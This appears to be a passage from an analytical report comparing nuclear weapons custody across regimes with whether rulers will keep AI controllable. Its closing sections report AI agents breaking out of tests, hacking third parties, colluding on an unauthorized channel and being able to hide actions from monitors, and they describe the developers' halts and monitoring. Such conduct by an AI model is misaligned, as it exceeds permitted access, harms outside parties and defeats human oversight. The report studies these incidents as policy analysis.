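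| China, 1979–2026 | Autocracy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unknown | None known |
| South Africa, 1980s | Autocracy (disputed) | No | No | Yes | Unknown | None known |
| Pakistan, 1998–2026 | Autocracy (disputed) | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | None known |
| North Korea, 2006–2026 | Autocracy | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Claimed in law |

South Africa counts as an autocracy because most of its people could not vote. Pakistan counts as one because the army keeps the weapons whoever wins an election. Britain has a single row because, according to Arceneaux, the Royal Air Force already had sole custody of the bombs in the 1950s and no lock stopped its crews from using them. Iraq is missing because it never had a nuclear weapon.

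Half of the entries for locks are unknown, so a test of that column would not be very informative. Predelegation, which means authorizing commanders in advance, is easier to count. It was only slightly more common in democracies (three of seven periods) than in autocracies (two of seven). Fear of decapitation matches the cases better than regime type does. All five periods with predelegation are among the eleven in which leaders feared decapitation, though the probability of that happening at random is 0.23. In the other six of the eleven, leaders did not predelegate, as far as anyone knows.

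### Counting the cells

Custody is the fairest test of the popular claim because it is the safeguard most directly relevant to a coup. If we leave out North Korea and count "partly" as yes, five of the six autocratic periods (83 percent) had separate custody, compared with four of the seven democratic ones (57 percent).

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. Nine of the thirteen periods had separate custody and four did not. If regime type made no difference, any six of the thirteen would be equally likely to be the autocratic ones, and there are 1,716 ways to choose six. In 504 of them, exactly five of the six have separate custody, as in the actual record (126 ways to choose five of the nine, times four ways to choose the remaining one). In another 84, all six have it. The probability is therefore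 588 divided by 1,716, or 0.34. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they take a pattern seriously.

The result moves a long way when the doubtful cells change.

| Coding | Autocratic periods with separate custody | Democratic periods with separate custody | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 5 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 0.34 |
| "Partly" counts as no | 3 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 0.62 |
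| South Africa counts as a democracy | 4 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 0.49 |
| Pakistan counts as a democracy | 5 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 0.10 |
| North Korea included, with separate custody | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.28 |
| North Korea included, without it | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.50 |
| Every doubt settled in favour of the claim | 6 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 0.03 |
| Every doubt settled against the claim | 2 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 0.95 |

A researcher who believed the claim could classify Pakistan as a democracy, South Africa as an autocracy, French custody as absent and Soviet custody as present, and get the result in the second-to-last row without inventing any facts. A sceptic could also make democracies look stricter without inventing any. Pakistan's classification matters most because the table has no other autocratic period in which the launching service clearly guarded its own warheads.

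The result also depends on how the rows divide each country's history. If Pakistan counts as a democracy, the probability is 0.10. Also splitting Britain's row in 1969, when submarines replaced bombers, and the last American row in 1977, when the Minuteman codes left the launch centres, lowers it to 0.04. The two extra rows add no information about how regimes behave, because British and American leaders had mostly inherited their predecessors' arrangements. The test assumes that cases are independent, and these are not. If each country is counted once, with the arrangement it kept longest, three of four autocracies and three of five democracies had separate custody, and the probability rises to 0.60.

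With so few cases, the test could have detected only a very large difference. Even if all six autocratic periods had had separate custody, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at most three of the seven democratic periods had it too. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that regime type has no effect. The table can rule out only the strong claim that autocracies hold their warheads tightly and democracies do not, which India, Israel and the early United States contradict.

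Secrecy also biases the entries, because democracies release more of their old documents and so more of their lapses are on record. Eisenhower's instructions were secret, so an outsider filling in the American row in 1960 would have written "none known" under predelegation. China's entries may be wrong in the same way. If both Chinese periods turned out to have had such instructions, the table would show predelegation in four autocratic periods and three democratic ones.

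### Fear of a coup and regime type

Sorting the periods by fear of a coup instead of regime type gives the same count. Five of the six periods with that fear had separate custody, as did four of the seven without it. The two variables differ in only two rows, France and South Africa, and both had separate custody.

The table therefore cannot show that regime type helps explain who had separate custody once fear of a coup is accounted for. In the six periods with fear of a coup, four of the five autocratic ones had separate custody, as did the one democratic period, France's. In the seven without it, the one autocracy, South Africa, had separate custody, as did three of the six democratic periods. An exact test that compares regimes only within these groups gives a probability of 0.64. The corresponding test for fear of a coup, accounting for regime type, also gives 0.64, so the table is no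 better evidence that fear is the real cause.

Arceneaux's broader condition, any domestic threat to the regime, predicts separate custody slightly better. Under this condition South Africa counts as threatened, and six of the seven threatened periods had separate custody, compared with three of the six others. If threat and custody were unrelated, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur with a probability of 0.22. But every autocracy in the table faced a domestic threat, so we can't tell from these cases how a secure autocracy would have guarded its warheads. France is the only threatened democracy, so the case that fear of domestic threats explains custody better than regime type depends on why French leaders used gendarmes.

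Fear alone did not give Pakistan's civilian leaders control of the warheads, because they had no organisation strong enough to take them from the army. Stalin had a secret police, de Gaulle had the gendarmerie, and the Chinese party had a commission above every service. Regime type may matter here, because a ruling party that already keeps several armed organisations to watch each other can give one of them the warheads without building anything new. Elected governments can do the same if they have a civilian agency or a separate police force they trust, as India, Israel and France did.

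Distinguishing between types of autocracy has helped with the related question of which states seek nuclear weapons. Many studies had found that regime type made little difference, but Way and Weeks (2012) argued in *Making it Personal* that those studies had lumped different dictatorships together. When they separated out personalist regimes, these were substantially more likely to seek the bomb than democracies or other autocracies, and the result held across several ways of dating the programmes. The personalist rulers in their account rely on secret police and overlapping armed forces, which such rulers could also use to divide custody of nuclear weapons.

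The same sorting doesn't help much to explain who kept tight control. Mao kept his warheads with an independent organisation and, as far as anyone knows, gave nobody advance authority to launch them. Saddam Hussein told his missile crews to fire if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack, and Kim Jong Un has put automatic retaliation into law. All three dominated their regimes and had reason to fear their officers. They differed in how soon they expected an enemy to cut them off from their forces, and Mao's missiles were also hidden in a far larger country.

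Changes of regime within one country would be a cleaner test, since the geography and most of the weapons stay the same. Pakistan returned from military rule to elected governments in 2008, and the army kept control of the warheads. When the Soviet Union became Russia in 1991, the launch system apparently stayed the same. South Africa dismantled its bombs before most of its people could vote, so no democratic government had to decide who should control them.

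## 2019–2026: The case that rulers who fear losing power will keep AI under control

A ruler who fears his own officers has a reason to keep warheads away from them, and some people think the same fear will make him insist on AI he can control. Elon Musk says he put the argument to Chinese leaders in 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark has since used it to predict that China will not let anyone build an AI system powerful enough to overthrow its government. Others expect the same fear to make a ruler trust machines more than people, or to make him easy for a machine to manipulate.

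### Musk's warning in China

Elon Musk visited China at the end of May 2023. According to Butts, in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, Musk told two American congressmen in a live audio conversation on 12 July that he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a "digital superintelligence", an AI system far more capable than people, could take power from the Communist Party. He thought the warning had "resonated", because no government wants a machine to unseat it, and he believed China was regulating AI partly for this reason.

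Musk knows what he told the officials, but he could only guess what they thought. He also had reasons to describe them favourably. Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, and he wanted international rules on AI, which he said other countries resisted because they doubted that Beijing would join. Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson more or less confirmed the interest in international rules, but that does not show that the warning frightened anyone. Mike Gallagher, one of the congressmen, replied that party leaders would use AI for "total tech totalitarian control". Musk's and Gallagher's views are compatible, because a party that wants to control its people through AI needs the AI to obey the party.

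Tegmark, who teaches at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told a stronger version in late 2024. He said in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that Musk had "got a very strong reaction", that some of the officials had never thought about the danger, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. But the regulations he meant, on generative AI, came out on 13 July, about six weeks after Musk's visit. Officials had probably begun drafting them before Musk arrived. CNBC asked the foreign ministry and Tesla about the story and reported no answer from either.

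### Tegmark's argument from self-interest

Tegmark's prediction does not depend on the anecdote. He makes the full argument in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He believes that companies are closer to building AGI than anyone is to knowing how to control it. If so, the country that builds it first loses power to it, along with everyone else. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up no better off than the loser. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AGI, even without a treaty.

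He expects the United States and China each to set safety standards, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then press other countries to follow. Companies could sell "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control. They would have to hold back AGI until they could quantify its risk, as jet engine makers do when they show a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour.

An elected president would also lose power to an uncontrollable machine, so this reasoning gives no grounds to expect more caution from an autocracy. Tegmark offered a reason in July 2026, when he said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that the Chinese government "really likes to be in control" and would never tolerate a company building something that could overthrow it. He added that China had already been tougher on its AI companies than the United States had, citing rules on AI companions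 and on labels for AI-generated content. President Trump, in a clip played on the same programme, said that China had "virtually no controls". The rules Tegmark cited show that the party can make companies obey, but neither would stop a system that acted against its instructions.

Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, rejected Tegmark's prediction when CNBC asked her about it. She said people had also wrongly predicted that the party would limit the internet's development out of fear for its rule. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do inside the country.

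The nuclear record supports Schaefer more than Tegmark. None of the rulers in it is known to have put off building the bomb because he feared losing control of it. Way and Weeks found that personalist dictators, who have the most reason to fear their officers, were more likely than other rulers to seek it. These rulers wanted the weapon and then restricted who could touch it. But a bomb in a guarded depot is still useful to its owner, and if Tegmark is right, uncontrollable AGI would not be. Whether that deters rulers depends on whether they believe it before they build AGI. By Tegmark's own account, the people who favour racing ahead already accept that AI could take over, but expect to keep control of it.

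Chinese policy towards technology companies is a rough test of what the party will give up for control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the party reasserted control over these companies from 2020 to late 2022, then relaxed restrictions until early 2025 to help the economy grow. Musk's visit came during the relaxation. The party apparently put growth ahead of control at that point, although the restrictions covered much more than AI that might escape control. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reports that Beijing does fear AI, but the danger he describes comes from chatbots and online content, so it is mainly a reason for censorship.

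### Leaders who will not hand over decisions

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, comes closest to an argument from nuclear command. Its author thinks no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Adversaries could feed the machine false data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Above all, political leaders trust their own judgment too much to give up their most important decision. The author thinks autocrats are "even less inclined" to give it up, and cites China's Chairman Responsibility System, under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed so easily in 2024 to keep the decision under human control because neither would have considered the alternative.

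The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI-related work, none of which involved AI making nuclear decisions. This is better evidence than the command rule, since outsiders disagree about whether Xi can order a launch alone. But armies do not usually publish their most secret requirements.

The Soviet Union and North Korea do not fit the general claim about autocrats well. Perimeter was built to retaliate after the leaders were dead, and Kim Jong Un has written automatic retaliation into law. An autocrat may refuse to share the launch decision while he is alive and still arrange for a launch to happen without him. The commentary also covers only launch decisions. A leader who would never let a machine fire a missile may willingly let one choose surveillance targets, sort intelligence or write software, and a loss of control over AI would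 probably begin with uses like these.

### A subordinate in the palace

The historian Yuval Noah Harari agrees that autocrats have special reason to fear AI. In his interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that no democratic revolution ever overthrew a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He argues that every autocrat most fears a subordinate he cannot control, and that a ruler who adopts advanced AI acquires one.

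Harari then uses the same history to argue that autocracies are more vulnerable. When one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the state. Harari thinks paranoid rulers are easy to manipulate, and that an AI could learn to do it without much trouble. To gain control of a democracy, an AI would have to deal with courts, newspapers, legislators and voters. Harari therefore warns rulers like Vladimir Putin not to rush to embrace AI, which implies that their fear doesn't already keep them cautious.

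He also doubts that a centralized state would notice its mistakes in time. AI may help dictators by processing more information in one place than human officials could, but it will still make errors, and a dictatorship has few independent institutions to correct them.

The Soviet Union had an early experience of this problem with VRYAN, a KGB computer program that Horowitz and colleagues describe in their study of automation and nuclear stability. It was meant to track the balance of forces with the United States and show Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's output seemed to confirm the leaders' fears. Many of the leaders were trained engineers and may have found its numbers especially convincing. Frightened officials and leaders misled each other through the program,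 without the program itself deceiving anyone.

### Machines in place of officers

The best objection to the idea that fear makes rulers cautious comes from Horowitz and colleagues, who argue that a ruler who fears a coup may prefer automated nuclear forces because they need fewer officers. Unlike the officers it replaces, a machine cannot be bribed to join a plot. A ruler who distrusts both people and machines will therefore choose whichever he distrusts less.

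Automation also deprives such a ruler of people who might doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, with the highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, felt that something was wrong and put the odds of a real attack at about even. He correctly reported a malfunction.

Horowitz and colleagues see the security of a country's arsenal as the more general cause. A state that is confident it could retaliate after an attack has little to gain from risky automation, while a state that doubts this may accept the risk. They also describe how some people refuse to use a reliable system, while others trust a system so much that they stop checking it, as American Patriot missile crews did when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Neither error is limited to one type of regime. If the same reasoning holds for AI in general, a government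 that thinks it is losing the AI race will accept looser control, whether it is democratic or autocratic.

### Reconstructing the argument from warheads

None of these people argues from who guarded the warheads. Tegmark's nuclear parallel is the arms agreements that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made although their countries distrusted each other, and the AI Frontiers commentary is about launch authority. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She describes debates about secrecy, arms races, inspections, treaties and reactor safety, and does not describe any work that infers an autocrat's treatment of AI from his treatment of warheads. Her search covered only English-language work and left out studies that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so someone may have made the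 argument elsewhere. The version examined here is a reconstruction:

1. Rulers who feared a coup gave up readiness to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands.
2. Autocrats fear coups more than elected leaders do.
3. Powerful AI also threatens a ruler's hold on power.
4. Autocrats will therefore give up more speed and capability than democracies to keep AI controllable.

The nuclear record gives some support to the first two steps, though the cases are too few to show that regime type made a difference. The third step is plausible, but a ruler may protect himself against some kinds of threat and ignore others.

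Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who think AI is too different for it to be useful. She finds that scholars use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, and to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike. Predicting how a kind of government will behave requires a closer match, because the motives and the available controls would also have to be similar. Scholars in her review also warn that history happened only once, so we can't see what would have happened otherwise.

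### Matching the threats

Breaking negative control down into the threats it meets makes the analogy easier to test. The table matches each threat to its AI counterpart.

| Threat | Nuclear controls | AI counterpart | Controls to expect by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue insider | Two-person rule, vetting, codes kept elsewhere | An employee alters a system or uses it without permission | Access limits, approval by a second person, vetting |
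| Theft | Guarded depots, coded locks | A spy copies the model | Guarded computers, few copies, encryption |
| Coup | Custody in a separate organisation | Plotters take over systems used by the police or army | Separate custodians, loyalty checks on operators |
| Accident | Electrical barriers, parts that fail safely | A system fails in a way nobody intended | Testing and safe shutdown, in any regime |
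| System acting on its own | None, because a warhead cannot act | A system pursues a goal that nobody approved | None |

The insider threat carries over most easily from nuclear weapons to AI. A government or company can require two people to approve changes to an important AI system, just as two people must be present with a warhead. A ruler who fears disloyalty has an obvious reason to want this. But engineers work on AI systems every day, while custodians rarely handle warheads, so strict access limits would slow AI work much more.

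Theft is a harder case. Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Anybody who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. An inventory can reveal a missing warhead but not a copied model, because the original stays in place. In this way, the weights are more like a warhead design than a warhead. Pakistan's custody of its warheads did not stop the A. Q. Khan network from copying warhead designs. Hatz reports that one scholar, Ord, concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, where Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb programme.

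The strongest argument that autocrats will be cautious with AI is the risk of a coup. An army or police force that relies on AI gives great power to whoever commands the systems. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, some commanders reportedly agreed to block the plotters' orders. A machine that obeyed anyone with the right password would have carried out those orders. A ruler who understood this would want the systems to obey only him, or he might give the passwords to an organisation outside the army's control. He would also check the loyalty of the people running the systems. China's crackdown on technology companies fits the prediction that rulers who fear losing power will control AI, if the party saw the companies' owners as rivals, although the party had economic motives as well.

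Fear of losing power does little to prevent accidents. American designers could aim for a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental detonation because they understood how a bomb detonates. Engineers cannot yet make a similar calculation for AGI, which is why Tegmark wants to keep it off the market. Preventing accidents also depends on people reporting problems, so a ruler who punishes bad news may do worse than a democracy. VRYAN's reports suggest how this could happen.

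### A system that acts on its own

Unlike a warhead, an AI system can act against its instructions. Harari describes the atom bomb as a tool whose owners chose which cities to bomb, whereas AI can make decisions itself. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of a controlled test and hacked into other companies, which Tegmark called a "canary in the coal mine". Guards and passwords against outsiders would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had started the test itself.

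In the nuclear comparison, such a system is more like an officer than a warhead. Soviet and Chinese leaders controlled officers by withholding warheads from them, dividing tasks between organisations and having one service watch another. An AI developer can similarly limit what a system can reach, split a job among several systems and have one monitor the others. But rulers also relied on fear of punishment, which has no obvious equivalent for a machine, and dividing the work helps only if the systems do not cooperate against the developer. Rulers also had long experience with ambitious officers, which developers do not have with such systems.

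Because of this difference, the nuclear record predicts only some of the controls that AI would need. It suggests that a ruler who fears a coup will restrict access to powerful AI, assign it to people he trusts and check those people repeatedly. It gives no direct reason to expect him to fund research into why systems disobey, or to delay a useful system because nobody can reliably correct it. He could adopt every nuclear control in the table and still have an AI system that disobeys him. If he blames a strange result on a disloyal engineer, he may replace the person best able to fix it.

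### A permissive action link for AI

Some people have proposed "Permissive Action Links for AI". Modeled on the nuclear lock, these would keep a system from running, or from doing certain things, until someone outside it supplied a code. They could help against theft and unauthorized use. Someone would still have to decide who should hold the code, a question Wiesner put to the Joint Chiefs in 1962. A company that kept the code beside the system would gain as little control as the Air Force did over its Minuteman crews before 1977.

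A coded lock, such as a permissive action link, works on a warhead partly because the warhead has only one function and nobody needs to use it in peacetime. An AI system has to be unlocked to be useful, and most of the danger begins then, so a similar lock would protect an idle system better than one in use. If the system could write software and send messages, it might also help somebody get around the lock.

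Giving such a lock to another country is a separate problem. In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China, including failed ones. He found that success depended mostly on the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A general description is not enough to share a complex device, so engineers from both countries have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing secrets about its own weapons.

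Ding's finding matters for the argument about autocrats because a ruler who wants control may lack the means to achieve it. In 1964 China probably had no locks for its warheads, and it kept them in separate storage. An autocrat without good technical controls for AI could also lock a system away, but then he couldn't use it. To share better controls, another country might have to reveal how its own AI worked. Each side might also suspect that the other had hidden a way to switch the system off.

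Better locks can also encourage wider deployment. American officials accepted nuclear weapons near the front in Europe partly because they expected coded locks to keep the weapons under control. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it leads competitors to release less mature systems sooner. A ruler who trusted his locks might therefore take risks he would otherwise avoid.

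### Private owners, copies and everyday use

Truman could decide who held the atomic bombs because his government owned them. Private companies build and own most advanced AI systems, which Hatz lists as one of the main differences between the two fields. An elected government may therefore be unable to decide who holds these systems without passing a law or reaching an agreement with the companies. An autocrat can usually give companies orders with less resistance, which may be a better reason than fear of losing power to expect tighter control in China. But companies everywhere want customers, and a government that depends on them for growth has to decide how much growth to give up for control, as the Chinese party did in 2022. Many of the controls on AI are the companies' own, so comparing the United States and China is partly a comparison of their companies.

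AI weights can be copied, which makes them harder to keep in custody even for a determined government. Once a company publishes its weights, no one can regain custody of them. Hatz notes that nuclear weapons have no direct parallel to this. Several works in her review therefore propose controlling the advanced chips that train and run AI, as governments control uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, although inspectors would find them harder to detect than radioactive material. A ruler who controls chips can limit who runs powerful AI systems in the country, but this doesn't make the systems obey.

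AI is also useful in nearly every part of an economy, so a ruler gives up more by restricting it than by restricting warheads. China could store its warheads in a mountain because they still deterred an attack from there. The AI Frontiers commentary puts China's arsenal at 16 percent of the American one, and argues that leaders would not tolerate being that far behind in AI because they think the winner of that race takes everything. Rivals abroad would then push a ruler to deploy AI faster, while his fear of rivals at home pushed him to control it more tightly. He could respond to both pressures by building the most capable system he can and limiting which of his own citizens may use it, which is what Schaefer expects of China.

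## 2023–2026: What governments and companies have done to keep AI controllable

In 2026 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training of their newest AI systems after their systems broke into computers without permission. No government ordered the halts. China's binding rules in these years dealt mostly with what AI tells the public, although China should have gone further than the United States to keep AI controllable if rulers who fear a coup care most about control. The comparison is uneven because Chinese companies publish much less about their own failures than American companies do.

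The same questions apply to each country. Does the law require anyone to monitor, override or stop an AI system? Do developers publish safety rules for themselves, and do outsiders test the systems? How much money and how many staff go into control, and has anyone delayed or halted work for safety?

### What China's rules control

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. A provider that finds its system producing illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft of the rules in April 2023, before Elon Musk's visit to China.

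Two earlier sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, already required companies to evaluate the safety of their algorithms. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that these evaluations were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the 2023 rules similarly and adds that they gave little guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A company could obey all these rules and still be unable to stop an agent from copying files from someone else's server.

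In 2026 the rules extended somewhat beyond content. In March regulators required organisations whose AI work carries ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Certain activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. In April five agencies issued rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July. The regulations database Digital Policy Alert classes Article 10 of these rules as a performance monitoring requirement and describes a duty in Article 19 to give users a convenient way to exit. Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) lists bans on content that could encourage minors to behave unsafely or provoke extreme emotions in them.

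The monitoring and exit provisions in China's December 2025 draft rules on AI companions are mainly meant to keep people from depending on a chatbot, and the exit lets a user leave a conversation rather than giving anyone control over the system. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported that the draft covered neither companies' internal use nor products for overseas users. A rule of that scope would not apply to the American incidents of 2026, which happened inside developers' own tests.

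The rules are better evidence of how quickly the state can make companies act. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents ahead of the new rules. IAPP also discusses new Chinese rules on AI agents, which come closer to addressing what a system does.

### Controllable by whom?

Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Such statements are hard to interpret because the word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Sheehan thinks that in context the leaders meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, not whether the systems themselves obey. On his reading, the party's first concern resembled the older concern about who holds nuclear weapons.

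In China, the worry about systems that escape control came from scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, and his co-authors published a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. They expected a catastrophe unless somebody developed countermeasures. Gao had unusual access to the leadership, as the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay "always under human control", and in October 2023 Xi Jinping put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative. A few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Sheehan points out that Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making.

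The clearest statement came in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a meeting of party leaders that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan is confident that this does not refer to censorship, because the sentence appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section briefly mentions AI-generated content. The party's follow-up texts were less clear. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research into the "safety and controllability" of large models.

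Two months later a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025. The first version warned that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This is close to the danger that Max Tegmark thinks will make the party hold back, so Chinese officials had at least considered it. But the framework is advisory, and nobody has to give up speed or capability to comply with it. Sheehan also found that policy advisers still quoted an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Catching up with the United States remained a top priority.

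### What Chinese developers publish and test

Most of the Chinese safety research that Sheehan surveyed in 2024 came from universities. The leading AI companies published relatively little, unlike their American counterparts. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab was among the most productive institutions, and its director, Bowen Zhou, argued that year that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Zhipu AI, a start-up, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that developers made in Seoul in May 2024.

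In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that covered testing their own models. Early in 2025, a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. The companies' commitments show that safety has become respectable among Chinese developers, but not how often a company tests a model or whether a bad result has ever stopped a release.

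No Chinese developer is known to have halted training for safety reasons, or to have reported that its agents broke into someone else's systems. Perhaps none has had such an incident, or a company may have told only the regulator, or nobody. Secrecy distorts the nuclear record in the same way.

China's policy on openly published models is firmer evidence, because the leadership announces it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi urged other countries in July to use open-source AI, and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Since nobody can recall published weights, a ruler who treated AI as Mao treated warheads would be unlikely to offer them to other governments. Xi may believe that today's models are too weak to threaten the party, in which case he loses little by sharing them and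 gains influence abroad.

### How agents got out of American tests

OpenAI's first halt of summer 2026 involved a model built to work on one task for a long time. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that such a model can solve hard, open-ended problems, but that its persistence gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

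The more serious case had already begun. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that somebody had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found four days later that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked.

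Because hundreds of the agents cooperated, having them watch one another would have given OpenAI little protection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, and an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions online. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

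Careless configuration does not fully explain all of this. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment "of this severity", meaning behaviour that departed badly from what the company intended. It has since added a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, to test whether a model will break the rules to finish. It also said the most worrying behaviour remains hard to find before release.

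### What the halts cost

OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let workloads resume one at a time as it checked them. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

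By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules. According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, and the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's own statement was more guarded. In it, the company described the evidence as preliminary and allowed some Astra training to continue in environments that met stricter security requirements. The framework therefore influenced OpenAI's actions, but OpenAI decided how to apply it and said in the same statement that it would revise it.

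OpenAI has accepted a lasting loss of speed to keep its most capable models under control. Detectors now inspect the models' internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By the company's own estimate, this monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what it uses to run the monitored models.

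Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning. At the end of August, most of this training had resumed and some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools, according to OODA Loop's summary of the company's statement. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had already started assigning around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April, and that this work took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary.

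OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses.

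The same report contains the best outside evidence on OpenAI's controls, and it is mixed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

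These halts are modest evidence of caution, because they were short and came only after agents had reached other people's computers. But they are the only publicly known cases in which developers stopped training advanced systems because they doubted their ability to contain them.

### Laws in America, Europe and Russia

American law did not require any of this. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost and not on how people used them. The state's weaker law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish a safety framework, which must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. New York's law takes effect in January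 2027, and neither state requires developers to prove that they can stop their systems.

The federal government preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", using his administration's name for AI, short for superintelligence.

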